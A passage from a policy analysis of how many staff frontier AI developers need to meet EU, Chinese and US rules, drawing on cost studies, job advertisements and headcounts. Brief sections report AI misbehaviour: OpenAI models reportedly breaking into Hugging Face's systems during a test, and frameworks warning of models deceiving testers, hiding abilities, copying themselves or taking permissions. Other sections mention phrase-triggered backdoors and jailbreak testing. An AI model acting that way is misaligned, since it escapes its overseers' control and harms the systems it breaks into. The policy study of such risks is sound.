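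The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the draft law, spread the €400,000 figure. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* gave it as the most a typical small or mid-sized company would pay if it deployed a high-risk system. ITIF's *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe* (2021), which summarises the think tank's report, also ties the costs to the duties for high-risk AI.

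CEPS, the research institute that led the original study, objected. CEPS's *Clarifying the costs for the EU's AI Act* (2021) gives €193,000 to €330,000 for setting up a quality management system, meaning a company's documented procedures for meeting its obligations, and €71,400 a year for maintaining it. CEPS suspected that Mueller had added the higher set-up cost to the maintenance cost. He may have, but the original study by Renda and colleagues also gives that sum, €401,450, as the highest first-year cost for a company with 100 employees and no existing system.

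Renda and colleagues took most of the numbers behind the total from two interviews with a single health-software specialist at Philips, who described a company launching one medical device. They then asked participants at a workshop, and six of the 11 who responded thought his estimates the most realistic. The total includes only one full-time compliance employee, at €62,400 a year. Much of the rest pays for setting up systems and for outside audits.

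Renda and colleagues also separated fixed from variable costs. Their cost estimate is €264,400–401,450 for a company with 100 employees and about €216,000–319,000 for one with 50. The smaller company's estimate is only about a fifth lower, partly because they assumed that even the smallest company needs the full-time compliance employee.

The dispute over these numbers was mostly about what to count as new. In ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021), Mueller defended including the quality management system. Commission staff called this misleading because most companies making AI systems already have one. CEPS similarly noted that the 17 percent figure applies in full only to a company that doesn't already meet any of the requirements. Renda and colleagues expected existing good practice to reduce it to 11 percent by 2025. Staffing estimates have the same weakness, since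 a developer that already employs 16 evaluators may not need to hire more.

The €31 billion figure in the title of Mueller's report departed further from the original study. According to CEPS, Mueller probably applied the 17 percent to all European AI spending, although the study assumed that only a tenth of systems would be high-risk. A Commission official quoted by Tech Monitor, a technology news site, called the report's cost estimates "largely overstated" for the same reason.

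*Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) drops this qualification and applies the €400,000 to "some AI systems and models", which a reader could easily take to include the models behind ChatGPT. The paper uses the figure to argue that companies have a reason to arrange their business so that the Act's stricter duties don't apply. That may well be true, but the figure is poor evidence that it is true of frontier developers.

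### An estimate for general-purpose models

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, estimated the cost of complying with the EU AI Act for general-purpose models. It based the estimate on the version of the Act that the European Parliament proposed in June 2023, which required evaluations, technical documentation and a quality management system. It assumed that each model would need five additional people for 3 to 5.3 months, depending on how much computing power the developer used for training. Two would be scientists or red-teamers, and three would work in operations or law. Another 1.5 full-time-equivalent staff would support the outside evaluators for one to three months, or longer if the model failed and needed a second evaluation.

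Over a year, these assumptions come to between 1.4 and 2.9 FTE per model. The Future Society added a flat €360,000 for documentation and the quality management system, whatever the model's size. It based this on a cost of about €330,000 for the quality management system, which matches the top of the range that Renda and colleagues derived from the medical-device example. The estimate for frontier AI therefore also seems to include a number from one specialist's experience at Philips.

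The estimated compliance cost grows much more slowly than the investment in a model. Between training runs of 10^24 and 10^26 operations, the developer's investment rises from €61 million to almost €2 billion, while the compliance cost rises from about €0.8 million to €1.4 million. The compliance cost therefore falls from 1.34 percent of investment to 0.07 percent. The Future Society used this result to argue for the stricter rules it wanted, but it also chose assumptions that raise the estimated cost, such as San Francisco salaries.

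The EU rows of the worked example total 13.4 FTE, which would cost between €2.7 million and €5.7 million a year at the salaries The Future Society used (€200,000 to €425,000). The Future Society's own estimate for GPT-4 was about €1 million. Most of the difference comes from the security seat and the oversight posts, which its estimate did not include. It also excluded testing that companies already did, whereas the worked example counts all required work.

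The Future Society calculated its percentages before the Code and SB 53 added further duties, so they don't cover those duties. Even so, both calculations suggest that a developer without a mass-market chatbot in China needs between a few people and a few dozen to do the required work. If a frontier developer has hundreds of safety researchers, it probably hired most of them for other reasons.

### How much of the work software can do

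The worked example already relies on an automated filter. Without it, spending two minutes on each of the 10 million daily conversations would take about 69,000 FTE. The filter is a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories such as harmless and suspicious, and each improvement in its accuracy reduces human work.

AI can also speed up evaluations and paperwork. A program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, a second model can grade the answers, and a third can draft the Model Report from the results. People still have to decide what to test and whether the grades make sense. The Code expressly accepts automation in one security task, allowing a developer to use automated reviews instead of its security team to check software that can reach unreleased model weights.

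In *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, Marino and Lane (2026) propose automating much more. One program, the Inspector, would continuously check an AI system against the law, and another, the Mechanic, would repair any fault by changing the data, the model or the documents. They argue that AI systems change too fast for people to keep up. Their proposal is a research plan, though, and they describe manual checks by human experts as the current norm. They also say the Inspector would need a way to verify information from outside suppliers, for example about training data, and that this problem is unsolved. If the Inspector wrongly passed a system, the company could face a penalty without knowing that anything was wrong.

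Some of the rules limit how far a developer can replace people with AI. The Chinese standard still calls for people to review safety labels, and the Code's example of an oversight arrangement requires a human executive. The Code also counts AI models as possible insider threats, so a developer that uses a model to monitor security alerts must also guard against that model. Evaluators must reduce the risk that a model deceives them during a test, which is harder if a copy of the same model grades the answers.

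If AI took over 80 percent of the evaluations, report-writing, documentation, incident investigations, question updates, monitoring and Californian paperwork, the example's total would fall from about 25 FTE to 15. About 12 of those 15 would be for work that needed as many people as before: the security seat, oversight, contact with Chinese officials, and the manual checks and label reviews. The security seat would still take five people even if AI dealt with most of the alerts, because someone has to be there for the rest. The evaluations would need only 0.6 FTE.

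A developer might not cut its staff by that much. Evaluators who save time could run more tests, and the AI Office could decide that a team of one or two is inadequate however good its software is. The developer might also give all 25 FTE of work to existing staff or contractors, so the number of new employees could be anywhere from zero to more than 25.

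## Finding out whom developers have hired, and why

The estimate of about 25 FTE covers the work that the rules require of a hypothetical developer, so it can't show whom real developers have hired. The largest developers don't publish how many people work on safety or compliance, and outsiders have to rely on job advertisements, company documents, journalists' counts and interviews with workers.

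### What job advertisements show

A job advertisement shows that a company wants to fill a post, but not whether it did. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) studied openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind. They warn that one listing could lead to one hire, ten or none.

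In early March 2026, sales and related work made up 31 percent of Anthropic's openings and 28 percent of OpenAI's, up from 17 and 18 percent a year earlier. Research made up 12 percent at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI. The article gives no share for safety or compliance. The research share is not a substitute, because it excludes lawyers and compliance officers and includes people who make models more capable.

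OpenAI's 21 openings for chip development were 3 percent of its total, which implies about 700 openings, roughly 50 of them in research. A dozen compliance openings would be less than 2 percent of the total, so a large increase in compliance hiring could easily go unnoticed within a broader category.

Epoch AI's study of Chinese companies, *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), also gives no share for safety, compliance or content review. It looked at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June 2026, using the postings to learn about the companies' chips, products, locations and experience requirements. The ByteDance and Alibaba postings seem to come mainly from their AI research teams, Seed and Qwen. If so, the study would miss content reviewers who work elsewhere in those companies.

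One analyst did publish a safety category. In *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, Lindsay used an AI model to sort openings at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and found the most safety openings at Anthropic. The category combines AI safety with security engineering and with trust and safety, the industry's name for work against abusive users and content. Legal posts are grouped with finance and human resources instead. Lindsay's safety figure would therefore rise if a lab advertised for a few more security engineers, but not if it advertised for a team of AI Act lawyers.

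Some staff also move into safety work without answering an advertisement. MATS Research, which trains AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. It found that frontier developers rely heavily on their existing engineers to turn safety research into working safeguards, because those engineers already know the company's systems. A developer could therefore move engineers to legally required work without advertising the posts.

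Counting advertisements can also make hiring look larger than it is. A job site listed Anthropic's *AI Compliance Officer* (2026), a post in Dublin, on 12 June. Anthropic was advertising it again on 12 August under the same reference number. A researcher who added up each month's new listings would count this vacancy twice.

### Counts of people already employed

The best-known headcount comes from Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026). Olson asked AI developers for their numbers, and when they declined, she asked the business intelligence firm Glass.ai to estimate them. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work.

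*Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column reprinted in Mint, reports that 373 people were identified at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees. That is at most about 3.4 percent of the workforce. Anthropic had 119 of the 373.

The true number could be higher or lower. Glass.ai probably missed people whose public profiles don't describe their work. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all objected that its estimates were too low, but none offered another figure. Anthropic said safety was part of all its key teams. But Glass.ai also included safety fellows on temporary contracts and people who take part in bug bounties, which pay outsiders to find flaws. Olson describes the 373 as working full time on safety, which seems unlikely for bug bounty participants.

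Even if Glass.ai missed half of the safety staff, the real share would be only about 7 percent. But the count is a poor measure of the law's effect. It covers a single date, and it combines people who align models with human values, people who secure them and people who try to stop chatbots from worsening users' mental illness. It also doesn't distinguish the staff whom companies hired because of a rule.

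Company filings give better totals, because a company can face legal action for misleading investors. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi's review of the document that a company files before selling shares to the American public. Dividing Glass.ai's 119 safety staff by that total would give a misleading 2.2 percent, because the count dates from March and Anthropic tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*.

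Anthropic has also published a report on its workforce. The technical share of its staff fell from 61 to 56 percent in a year, while sales, finance and recruitment grew faster, according to Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*. These categories are too broad to show much about safety hiring. A specialist in biological weapons tests would probably count as technical and an AI Act lawyer as non-technical, so hiring both could leave the percentages unchanged.

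Z.ai and MiniMax publish financial reports too. Wu and colleagues use them to compare the two companies' revenue, but don't say how many employees each company has in each function. Even a breakdown into research, sales and administration wouldn't identify content reviewers who worked for a contractor.

The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires can show which executive is responsible for severe risks, but the name alone doesn't show how many people work for that executive or whether the law created the job. Anthropic already had someone running its framework when Campos compared that person with the monitoring executive in the EU's Code. Anthropic says the law leaves developers flexibility in how they implement their safety measures.

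### Advertisements that name the rules

Job advertisements are most useful for the reasons employers give for hiring. OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, EU*, which is now closed to applications, gave the role's immediate focus as "the complexity and amount of legal work needed for AI Act implementation". OpenAI's *Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance* covers the AI Act together with two laws on online content, the EU's Digital Services Act and the UK's Online Safety Act. An earlier advertisement, OpenAI's *Senior Legal Program Manager* (2025), sought someone to manage large compliance projects.

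Anthropic's job advertisements show how a developer can divide this work. The *Regulatory Programs Manager*'s duties include maintaining compliance documents, assessing risks and coordinating responses to regulators. The *AI Compliance Officer* would link each legal obligation to an internal control, have the controls tested regularly, prepare for audits and report to the board. The *Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation* would work on US law, including safety frameworks, model documentation and incident reports. The *Regulatory Counsel, Content & Frontier AI Regulation* would work mainly on online content and also deal with the EU's AI Office.

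The European developer Mistral AI (2026) advertised for a regulatory lawyer in Paris to advise its product, engineering and public affairs teams. Open Technology Fund, an American non-profit that supports internet freedom, published *A Silent, Silencing Industry* (2025), a study that reproduces an advertisement for reviewers who control content on Douyin, ByteDance's video platform in China. The study's author blurred the employer's name, so the employer could be ByteDance or a contractor.

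The table sorts these posts by their main kinds of work.

| Employer and post | Date | Rules or subjects named | Main kinds of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Technology Fund: reviewer for Douyin, employer's name blurred | From a study of 2015–2022 | Platform's content rules, users' reports | Content |
| OpenAI: Senior Legal Program Manager | 30 May 2025 | Global regulation | Legal |
| Anthropic: Regulatory Programs Manager | Online by July 2025 | AI Act, privacy, content, copyright | Documentation, legal |
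| Mistral AI: Product Regulatory Legal Counsel (EU) | 6 April 2026 | EU regulation | Legal |
| Anthropic: AI Compliance Officer | 12 June 2026 | AI Act; experience with SB 53 preferred | Oversight, documentation |
| OpenAI: Senior Counsel, EU | Undated | AI Act | Legal |
| OpenAI: Senior Counsel, AI & Product Compliance | Undated | AI Act, Digital Services Act, UK Online Safety Act | Legal |
| Anthropic: Regulatory Counsel, AI Regulation | Undated | US AI law; experience with SB 53 and the Code preferred | Legal, documentation |
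| Anthropic: Regulatory Counsel, Content & Frontier AI Regulation | Undated | Digital Services Act, UK Online Safety Act, AI Act | Legal |

None of the nine posts is mainly for catastrophic-risk work, partly because of how the sample was chosen. Job advertisements for lawyers are the most likely to name laws. An engineer who tests whether a model can write malware may do work that the AI Act requires, but the employer has little reason to mention the Act when advertising the job. The sample also includes no post for algorithm filing, so it can't show whether Chinese developers hire separate staff for that procedure.

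A search for the names of laws could easily miss jobs such as OpenAI's *Model Policy Manager*, even though some of the work may help the company comply with SB 53 or defend itself in court. The job is on a team that decides how models should respond on subjects including catastrophic risk, mental health and teenagers' safety. OpenAI says the work is needed because giving the public access to powerful models raises difficult questions.

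Another problem with searching for the word "safety" is that it would group together different kinds of jobs. It would find Mistral AI's *Model Behavior Architect, Safety*, but also OpenAI's *European AI Safety Policy Lead*, who had to judge how proposed laws would affect OpenAI's products and research. It would also find a specialist in sanctions and export controls at Anthropic, because the specialist's unit also handles compliance with AI safety regulation.

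The legal and compliance posts are senior and well paid. Anthropic offered its AI Compliance Officer €200,000 to €255,000 a year and preferred at least eight years of experience. The officer would eventually lead "a small team". Anthropic's US regulatory counsel would earn $335,000 to $385,000. OpenAI wanted at least ten years' experience for its product compliance lawyer. By comparison, technical posts at US developers required a minimum of 5.5 years on average, according to Wu and colleagues. This suggests that developers want a few experienced people to organise compliance, while other departments do much of the underlying work.

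### China's content reviewers

China's content-review workforce is far larger. The Open Technology Fund's study found more than 1.73 million advertisements for jobs with censorship duties between 2015 and 2022. A program trained for the study to recognise such advertisements identified about 560,000 with high confidence, so the larger figure probably includes many less certain cases.

Neither figure shows how many people were hired, because an employer might hire ten people through one advertisement, or repeat the advertisement every few months as reviewers leave. Early in the period, most of the jobs were for people such as editors and website managers, who spent a small part of their time censoring material. By 2018 most were full-time censorship jobs. The total includes many jobs outside the technology industry, since shopping malls and online shops also hired people to check their marketing.

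Reviewers often work for someone other than the company whose content they check. The study identified over 3,000 human resources companies, which made up 4.2 percent of the employers in this market but posted 10.1 percent of the advertisements. ByteDance, Tencent and the video platform Kuaishou all relied heavily on outsourced staff. ByteDance used a contractor called Renrui, then moved the work to one of its own subsidiaries. The same reviewers could therefore appear in ByteDance's headcount, a subsidiary's or a contractor's, depending on the year.

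Outsourcing also hides some of the people who label data for US developers. In March 2026, Denain and Hutcheson found 27 openings for human-data work at xAI but no dedicated labelling posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. They note that other developers also use human labellers but tend to outsource the work or hire less visibly.

Reports about individual companies give a better sense of the work. In *Service-Level Censorship*, part of a study of Chinese internet controls, Batke and Edelson cite a Chinese outlet's 2019 report that ByteDance had more than 3,000 reviewers in one city. They also cite a 2024 interview in which a reviewer at a major search engine said that frontline reviewers inspect more than 10,000 items a day and the people who check their work inspect around 50,000.

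Reviewing 10,000 items in an eight-hour day leaves less than three seconds for each. The staffing estimate allowed two minutes for each chatbot conversation, so 1,000 conversations a day would require 6.9 FTE. At the search engine's pace, they would require about 0.2 FTE. A conversation usually takes longer to read than a post or picture, so the true figure probably lies between the two. The interview is only one worker's account, but it shows how much the number of review jobs depends on how carefully the employer expects them to be done.

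These figures mainly describe the review of posts, pictures and videos. There is less evidence about chatbots. Batke and Edelson report that the software company Qihoo 360 uses human reviewers to check conversations and update its chatbot's list of blocked words, but they don't say how many. A company that already employs thousands of reviewers for a video platform could assign some of them to a chatbot without hiring anyone.

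The job advertisements also allow a rare test of whether penalties lead to hiring. The Open Technology Fund study compared the CAC's penalty announcements with the penalised companies' advertisements. It did not find convincing evidence that social media companies recruit more reviewers after being penalised, although news reports had suggested that they do. Recruitment seemed to follow the companies' markets and products more closely, especially the growth of video, which is hard to review automatically.

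Chinese law may still affect hiring. In 2016, after a letter calling for Xi Jinping to resign appeared on the website of Watching News, the authorities suspended the company and arrested its staff, according to the study. This gave other companies good reason to hire reviewers, even if the CAC never penalised them. The study concludes that political pressure creates the general demand for censors. Its test shows only that an individual penalty doesn't clearly raise the punished company's recruitment. The data end in 2022, before the Interim Measures on generative AI, so they can't show how much hiring those rules have added.

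### Testing whether the law caused the hiring

The evidence that a law caused a hire is strongest when the employer gives the law as the reason. OpenAI did this for its EU lawyer, and Anthropic did it for its AI Compliance Officer, citing the growth of AI regulation in the EU and elsewhere. The evidence is weaker for evaluators and security engineers, because developers already had other reasons to employ them. Comparing hiring before and after a law could help, but only if the comparison separates the law's effect from other changes.

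Growth is the most obvious complication. If a compliance team grew from 5 people to 15 while the whole company tripled in size, its share of the staff would stay the same. A researcher could therefore compare shares instead of numbers, and subtract the change at a similar company that the law affects less:

effect of the law = change at the exposed company − change at the less exposed company

Suppose compliance staff rose from 1 to 2 percent of the workforce at a developer exposed to the law, and from 1 to 1.6 percent at a less exposed one. The first developer's share rose by 0.4 percentage points more than the second's, and only that difference is the estimated effect of the law. This estimate assumes that the two shares would have changed by the same amount without the law.

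The published studies lack the data for this calculation. Epoch AI's articles don't give a compliance share, and Glass.ai counted safety staff only once. There are also few developers to compare. If the AI Act's strictest duties cover only 5 to 15 companies, one company's decision to open a large European office could determine the result. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google face both EU and Californian rules, so none of them is a good example of an unaffected company.

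MiniMax earned 73 percent of its 2025 revenue outside China, while Z.ai earned only 9.8 percent, according to Wu and colleagues. If foreign laws cause hiring, MiniMax should have more staff who deal with them, relative to its size, than Z.ai. But about 70 percent of MiniMax's revenue came from consumer products, including a companion chatbot, while Z.ai mostly installs models on business customers' own systems, so MiniMax might need more content and privacy staff even without stricter laws. Foreign revenue also includes revenue from outside the EU, so a comparison would need figures for each market.

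Companies hire before a law takes effect, so comparing hiring before and after that date is an unreliable way to measure the law's effect. OpenAI was advertising for a European AI Safety Policy Lead in June 2024, before the AI Act entered into force. Anthropic was looking for its Regulatory Programs Manager by July 2025, just before the duties for general-purpose models began to apply. It advertised for its AI Compliance Officer less than two months before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. A study that counted only hires made after August 2025 would treat the first two posts as normal staffing and underestimate the law's effect.

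Some apparently new jobs may also be old jobs with new titles. In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a Regulatory Programs Manager to run compliance programmes day to day, including work on the AI Act. In 2026, it advertised for a more senior person to "design, build, and run" its regulatory programme for frontier AI. The advertisements alone don't establish whether the second job was additional or whether the company had divided or upgraded the first. But they show that Anthropic wanted a specialist in AI regulation, whereas the earlier job had combined AI law with privacy, content and copyright.

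Customers also create some compliance work. The Regulatory Programs Manager would answer questions from customers and from companies that build on Anthropic's models. OpenAI's listing for a *Compliance Program Manager*, a post on content regulation and privacy, includes helping sales teams among the aims of the wider compliance team. A bank might demand evidence of good controls before buying any important software, whatever the AI Act requires. But some customers ask because they have legal duties of their own, so the law can indirectly create work for the developer.

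The effect of incidents on hiring is just as hard to separate from the effect of law. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI would have had reason to hire people to secure its test environments even if California had not sued. Deaths linked to chatbots gave companies reasons to employ mental health specialists before SB 243 took effect. If a company hires a specialist after both a lawsuit and a new law, the date of the hire doesn't show which mattered more.

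A law can also add work without adding jobs. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the number of contracts processed per legal employee at Anthropic rose 3.1-fold, according to Financial Express' account of the company's report. Contracts are different from regulatory submissions, but a similar gain in drafting Model Reports would let the same team write many more. A researcher who found no increase in staff could wrongly conclude that the law had no effect.

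### Data protection officers and online moderators

Two older EU laws show what better evidence would look like. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, requires public authorities and some companies, including those whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer. These organizations must give the officer's contact details to the regulator, which leaves an official record of the appointments.

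In 2016, the International Association of Privacy Professionals predicted that the GDPR would require at least 75,000 data protection officers worldwide. In 2019, it estimated that about 500,000 organisations in Europe had registered one. The association trains and certifies privacy staff, so it benefits if employers believe that demand is high. Even so, the law's influence is much clearer for data protection officers than for AI evaluators, because the GDPR required organisations to appoint an officer and report the appointment.

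The 500,000 registrations don't represent 500,000 new jobs, because one officer can serve several organisations, an outside firm can provide the service, and an existing employee can take on the role if their other duties don't conflict with it. A future count of AI compliance officers wouldn't show how many jobs were new either. If 15 developers each named an officer, the law would have created 15 appointments but perhaps far fewer new positions.

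The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to publish regularly how many content moderators they use for each official EU language, though it sets no minimum. In their first reports, in autumn 2023, TikTok reported 6,125 moderators and X, formerly Twitter, reported 2,294. According to the European Commission, X reported almost 20 percent fewer the following spring and had reduced its coverage from 11 EU languages to seven. The Commission asked the company for an explanation.

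The law did not prevent X from cutting moderators, but the law's reporting rule made the cut visible within months and gave the Commission a specific change to question. Frontier developers do not have to publish comparable staffing numbers for their evaluators.

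## Sorting the required work by the risk it addresses

Even an exact count of the staff a developer employs to comply with regulation would not show which risks they work on. The table sorts the main duties in the EU, China and the United States into catastrophic-risk, content, documentation, legal and oversight work. "Main" marks the kind of work that probably takes the most time, and "part" marks a smaller share.

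| Duty | Catastrophic risk | Content | Documentation | Legal | Oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **EU** | | | | | |
| Evaluate models for systemic risk | Main | Part | | | |
| Apply safeguards and protect model weights | Main | | | | |
| Write the safety framework and Model Reports | Part | | Main | | |
| Report serious incidents | Part | Part | Main | Part | |
| Appoint a risk executive, board committee and internal auditors | | | | | Main |
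| Keep technical documentation and summarise training data | | | Main | | |
| Follow a copyright policy and answer complaints | | Part | | Main | |
| Set up a compliance function for ChatGPT | | Part | | Part | Main |
| **China** | | | | | |
| Filter and label training data | | Main | | | |
| Maintain keywords and test questions, and check answers | | Main | | | |
| Monitor conversations and handle complaints | | Main | | | |
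| Check for backdoors and attacks on the model | Main | Part | | | |
| File the algorithm and the model | | Part | Main | Part | |
| Run an ethics committee | | | | | Main |
| **United States** | | | | | |
| Carry out the tests and safeguards in a safety framework | Main | | Part | | |
| Publish transparency reports and summarise internal use | | | Main | Part | |
| Report critical safety incidents | Part | | Main | Part | |
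| Run a whistleblower channel | | | | Part | Main |
| Protect chatbot users from self-harm, and children from sexual content | | Main | Part | | |
| Check internal controls under the White House Accord | Part | | | | Main |

The number of rows in each column is a poor guide to how many people the work requires. In the worked example of a developer that needs about 25 FTE, content work takes 10.1 FTE, catastrophic-risk work 8.9, oversight 3.0, and documentation and legal work together 3.3. All of the content work comes from the Chinese rules. If the Chinese chatbot became ten times as popular, content work would make up more than 80 percent of the total. The example leaves out the chatbot laws and the Digital Services Act, which would add content work.

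### Duties that are hard to place

Protecting model weights counts here as catastrophic-risk work because a thief could run a stolen model without its safeguards. But the weights are also among the company's most valuable trade secrets, so the company would pay for much of this protection without any law. In the worked example, five of the 8.9 FTE for catastrophic risk keep one position staffed day and night, mostly to watch for security alerts.

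How to classify work on an incident report depends on the incident. Reconstructing how a model broke into another company's systems is catastrophic-risk work. Investigating how a chatbot worsened a user's illness is closer to content work, even though a company may send both reports to the same office.

Self-harm protocols are the most debatable placement, because they can save lives. They are in the content column because staff detect certain conversations and change what the chatbot says, and because the harm usually affects one person at a time. A reader who cares more about total deaths than single disasters could reasonably place them beside pathogen tests.

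### The EU's four specified risks

The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, defines its four specified risks roughly as follows:

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk: a model enables an attack or accident, for example by making a weapon much easier to obtain or much more destructive.
- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, perhaps because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
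- Cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation: a model enables someone to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

Manipulation is the only one of the four that doesn't clearly fit the ordinary meaning of catastrophic risk, and SB 53's definition of the term does not mention it. A manipulation campaign could kill many people by deceiving a government into starting a war, but it could also swing an election without killing anyone. Testing for manipulation also resembles content work, because staff read a model's messages and judge how they would affect people.

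Signatories must draw on a much longer list when they look for other systemic risks. It includes risks to public mental health, privacy, the environment, economic security, democratic processes, and the welfare of animals and other non-humans. It also includes major accidents, discrimination, the concentration of power, illegal content such as sexual images of children, and hateful or false content.

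A risk from this list must still meet the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Insulting answers about an ethnic group might not meet it, because even much weaker models can produce them. A company that reads the definition strictly might test for little beyond the four specified risks, while a more cautious company might need specialists in mental health or elections.

### China's 31 risks

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), the national standard behind much of the Chinese workload, divides its 31 risks into five groups:

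- 8 violations of "core socialist values", which range from inciting people to overthrow the socialist system to pornography and false information;
- 9 types of discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender or occupation;
- 5 commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets;
- 7 violations of other people's rights, such as defamation and breaches of privacy;
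- 2 types of unreliable output in sensitive services, such as medical information.

Seventeen of the risks concern prohibited or discriminatory content, 12 concern commercial or personal rights, and 2 concern unreliable output. The list does not include weapons development or loss of control, although the technical document that preceded the standard mentioned such risks.

The standard also gives the 17 content risks more weight. A company needs at least 50 test questions for each of them and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The minimum bank of 2,000 questions must therefore include at least 850 on prohibited or discriminatory content and at least 280 on the other risks. The company can choose how to divide the remaining 870. The keyword list and the questions that a model should refuse need to cover only the 17 content risks.

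The technical document that preceded the standard mentioned weapons, malware and models that copy themselves, but Bit Wise found that it gave no further detail, and the drafters of the standard dropped the passage.

Some of the standard's security duties overlap with catastrophic-risk work. A company must check its model for backdoors, look for flaws in the software it builds on, and monitor for attacks on the model. A backdoor could make a model ignore its safeguards whenever its input contains a particular phrase, and an engineer who can find one may be able to find other hidden behaviour. The company must also separate the systems that train the model from those that serve users, which makes it harder for an intruder in the user-facing systems to reach the training systems. However, these duties mainly address outside attackers and leaks. The standard does not require a company to test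 whether the model itself would try to escape human control.

Newer Chinese documents do address that possibility. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), published by TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, warns that models may take system permissions without authorisation, deceive testers or hide their abilities. The framework also warns that AI is enabling people with little technical skill to carry out complex cyberattacks.

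The framework is not binding, but other rules may be. The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* reports that a May 2026 policy from three government bodies identifies "operational loss of control" as a risk of AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. Developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. China is also drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents. If that standard requires tests, the Chinese part of the table could soon include much more work on catastrophic risk.

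### SB 53 and the chatbot laws

American states cover the same subjects in separate statutes. SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act concern single, very large disasters. The companion chatbot laws concern users who may attempt suicide and children who see sexual images.

This difference affects how staff learn whether their work succeeds. A popular chatbot may receive messages from suicidal users every day, so a clinician can examine real conversations and count the cases the system missed. Evaluators of pathogen safeguards have no past AI-caused pandemics to study, so they have to infer the danger from indirect evidence, such as whether a model can answer difficult laboratory questions.

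Work on self-harm also grows with the number of users, unlike testing for dangerous capabilities. A company could therefore greatly expand its "safety" staff in response to the chatbot laws and lawsuits without adding anyone who works on the catastrophic risks SB 53 covers.

### Which tools and skills carry over

Content work could still help against catastrophic misuse if the same people and tools can stop dangerous requests. The software for blocking answers is probably the easiest part to reuse. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues asked five Chinese chatbots 80 politically sensitive questions in March 2025, each in English, traditional Chinese and simplified Chinese. They found filters outside the models that blocked users' questions, the models' answers or web search results. An engineer who runs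 such a filter could connect it to a classifier that detects biological weapons content instead of political content.

A filter of this kind can have a large effect. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* describes a test of how models respond to dangerous and harmless biology questions. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the dangerous questions almost 30 percent more over three months, after Google added service-level blocking. It still answered the harmless questions as often as before.

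Deciding what to block is harder. Fifteen specialists with PhD-level expertise wrote the test's 542 questions by hand and approved them over three rounds. They sorted the questions into 249 that models should refuse to answer for anyone, 149 that models should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 that are harmless. A content reviewer who knows which political phrases are forbidden can't make those distinctions. Keyword lists are also less useful in biology, because students and doctors use many of the same words as someone planning an attack.

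Monitoring for prohibited content is also partly useful for catching dangerous requests. The Standardization Administration of China requires companies to set rules for suspending users who repeatedly enter prohibited material, and the same system could suspend someone who keeps asking about pathogens. However, reviewers need to recognise a dangerous request. A person who spends a few seconds on each item could spot a banned slogan but would probably miss a significant change to a laboratory procedure.

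Adversarial testing is a more general skill, since people who try to make a chatbot break political rules learn how users disguise their requests. But the Chinese standard does little to develop it. Bit Wise found that the draft's tests were simple questions and answers and did not require testers to try to get past a refusal. A separate Chinese standard on machine learning security does cover resistance to attacks.

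Data filtering may be useful for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer without the developer's external filters. If the developer removed the most dangerous biology texts before training, the downloaded model would lack that knowledge, although someone could add it back with further training. The staff who now remove political texts know how to clean data at this scale, but they would need biologists to tell them what to remove.

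Content work helps least with loss of control, because there may be no malicious user to refuse. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so while trying to complete a test. To prevent such behaviour, staff need to secure test environments, study how a model acts over long tasks and check whether it deceives them. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that, in its latest monitoring of frontier models, safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control stagnated. An earlier edition of the monitoring, covering 15 developers worldwide in 2025, included a test of honesty. Only four models scored above 80 points and 30 percent scored below 50, according to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*.

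### How Chinese and US models handle dangerous requests

The newest tests suggest that Chinese models are often worse than leading US models at refusing dangerous requests. This is evidence that work on political content doesn't automatically make models safer in other ways.

The most detailed comparison is CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested the Chinese company Z.ai's open-weight model against models from OpenAI, Anthropic and other Chinese developers. It used three sets of requests:

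- On 30 cyber requests with a clearly malicious purpose, GLM-5.2 refused most, even when CAISI used publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards.
- On 10 tasks that involved building working attacks on software, it refused none.
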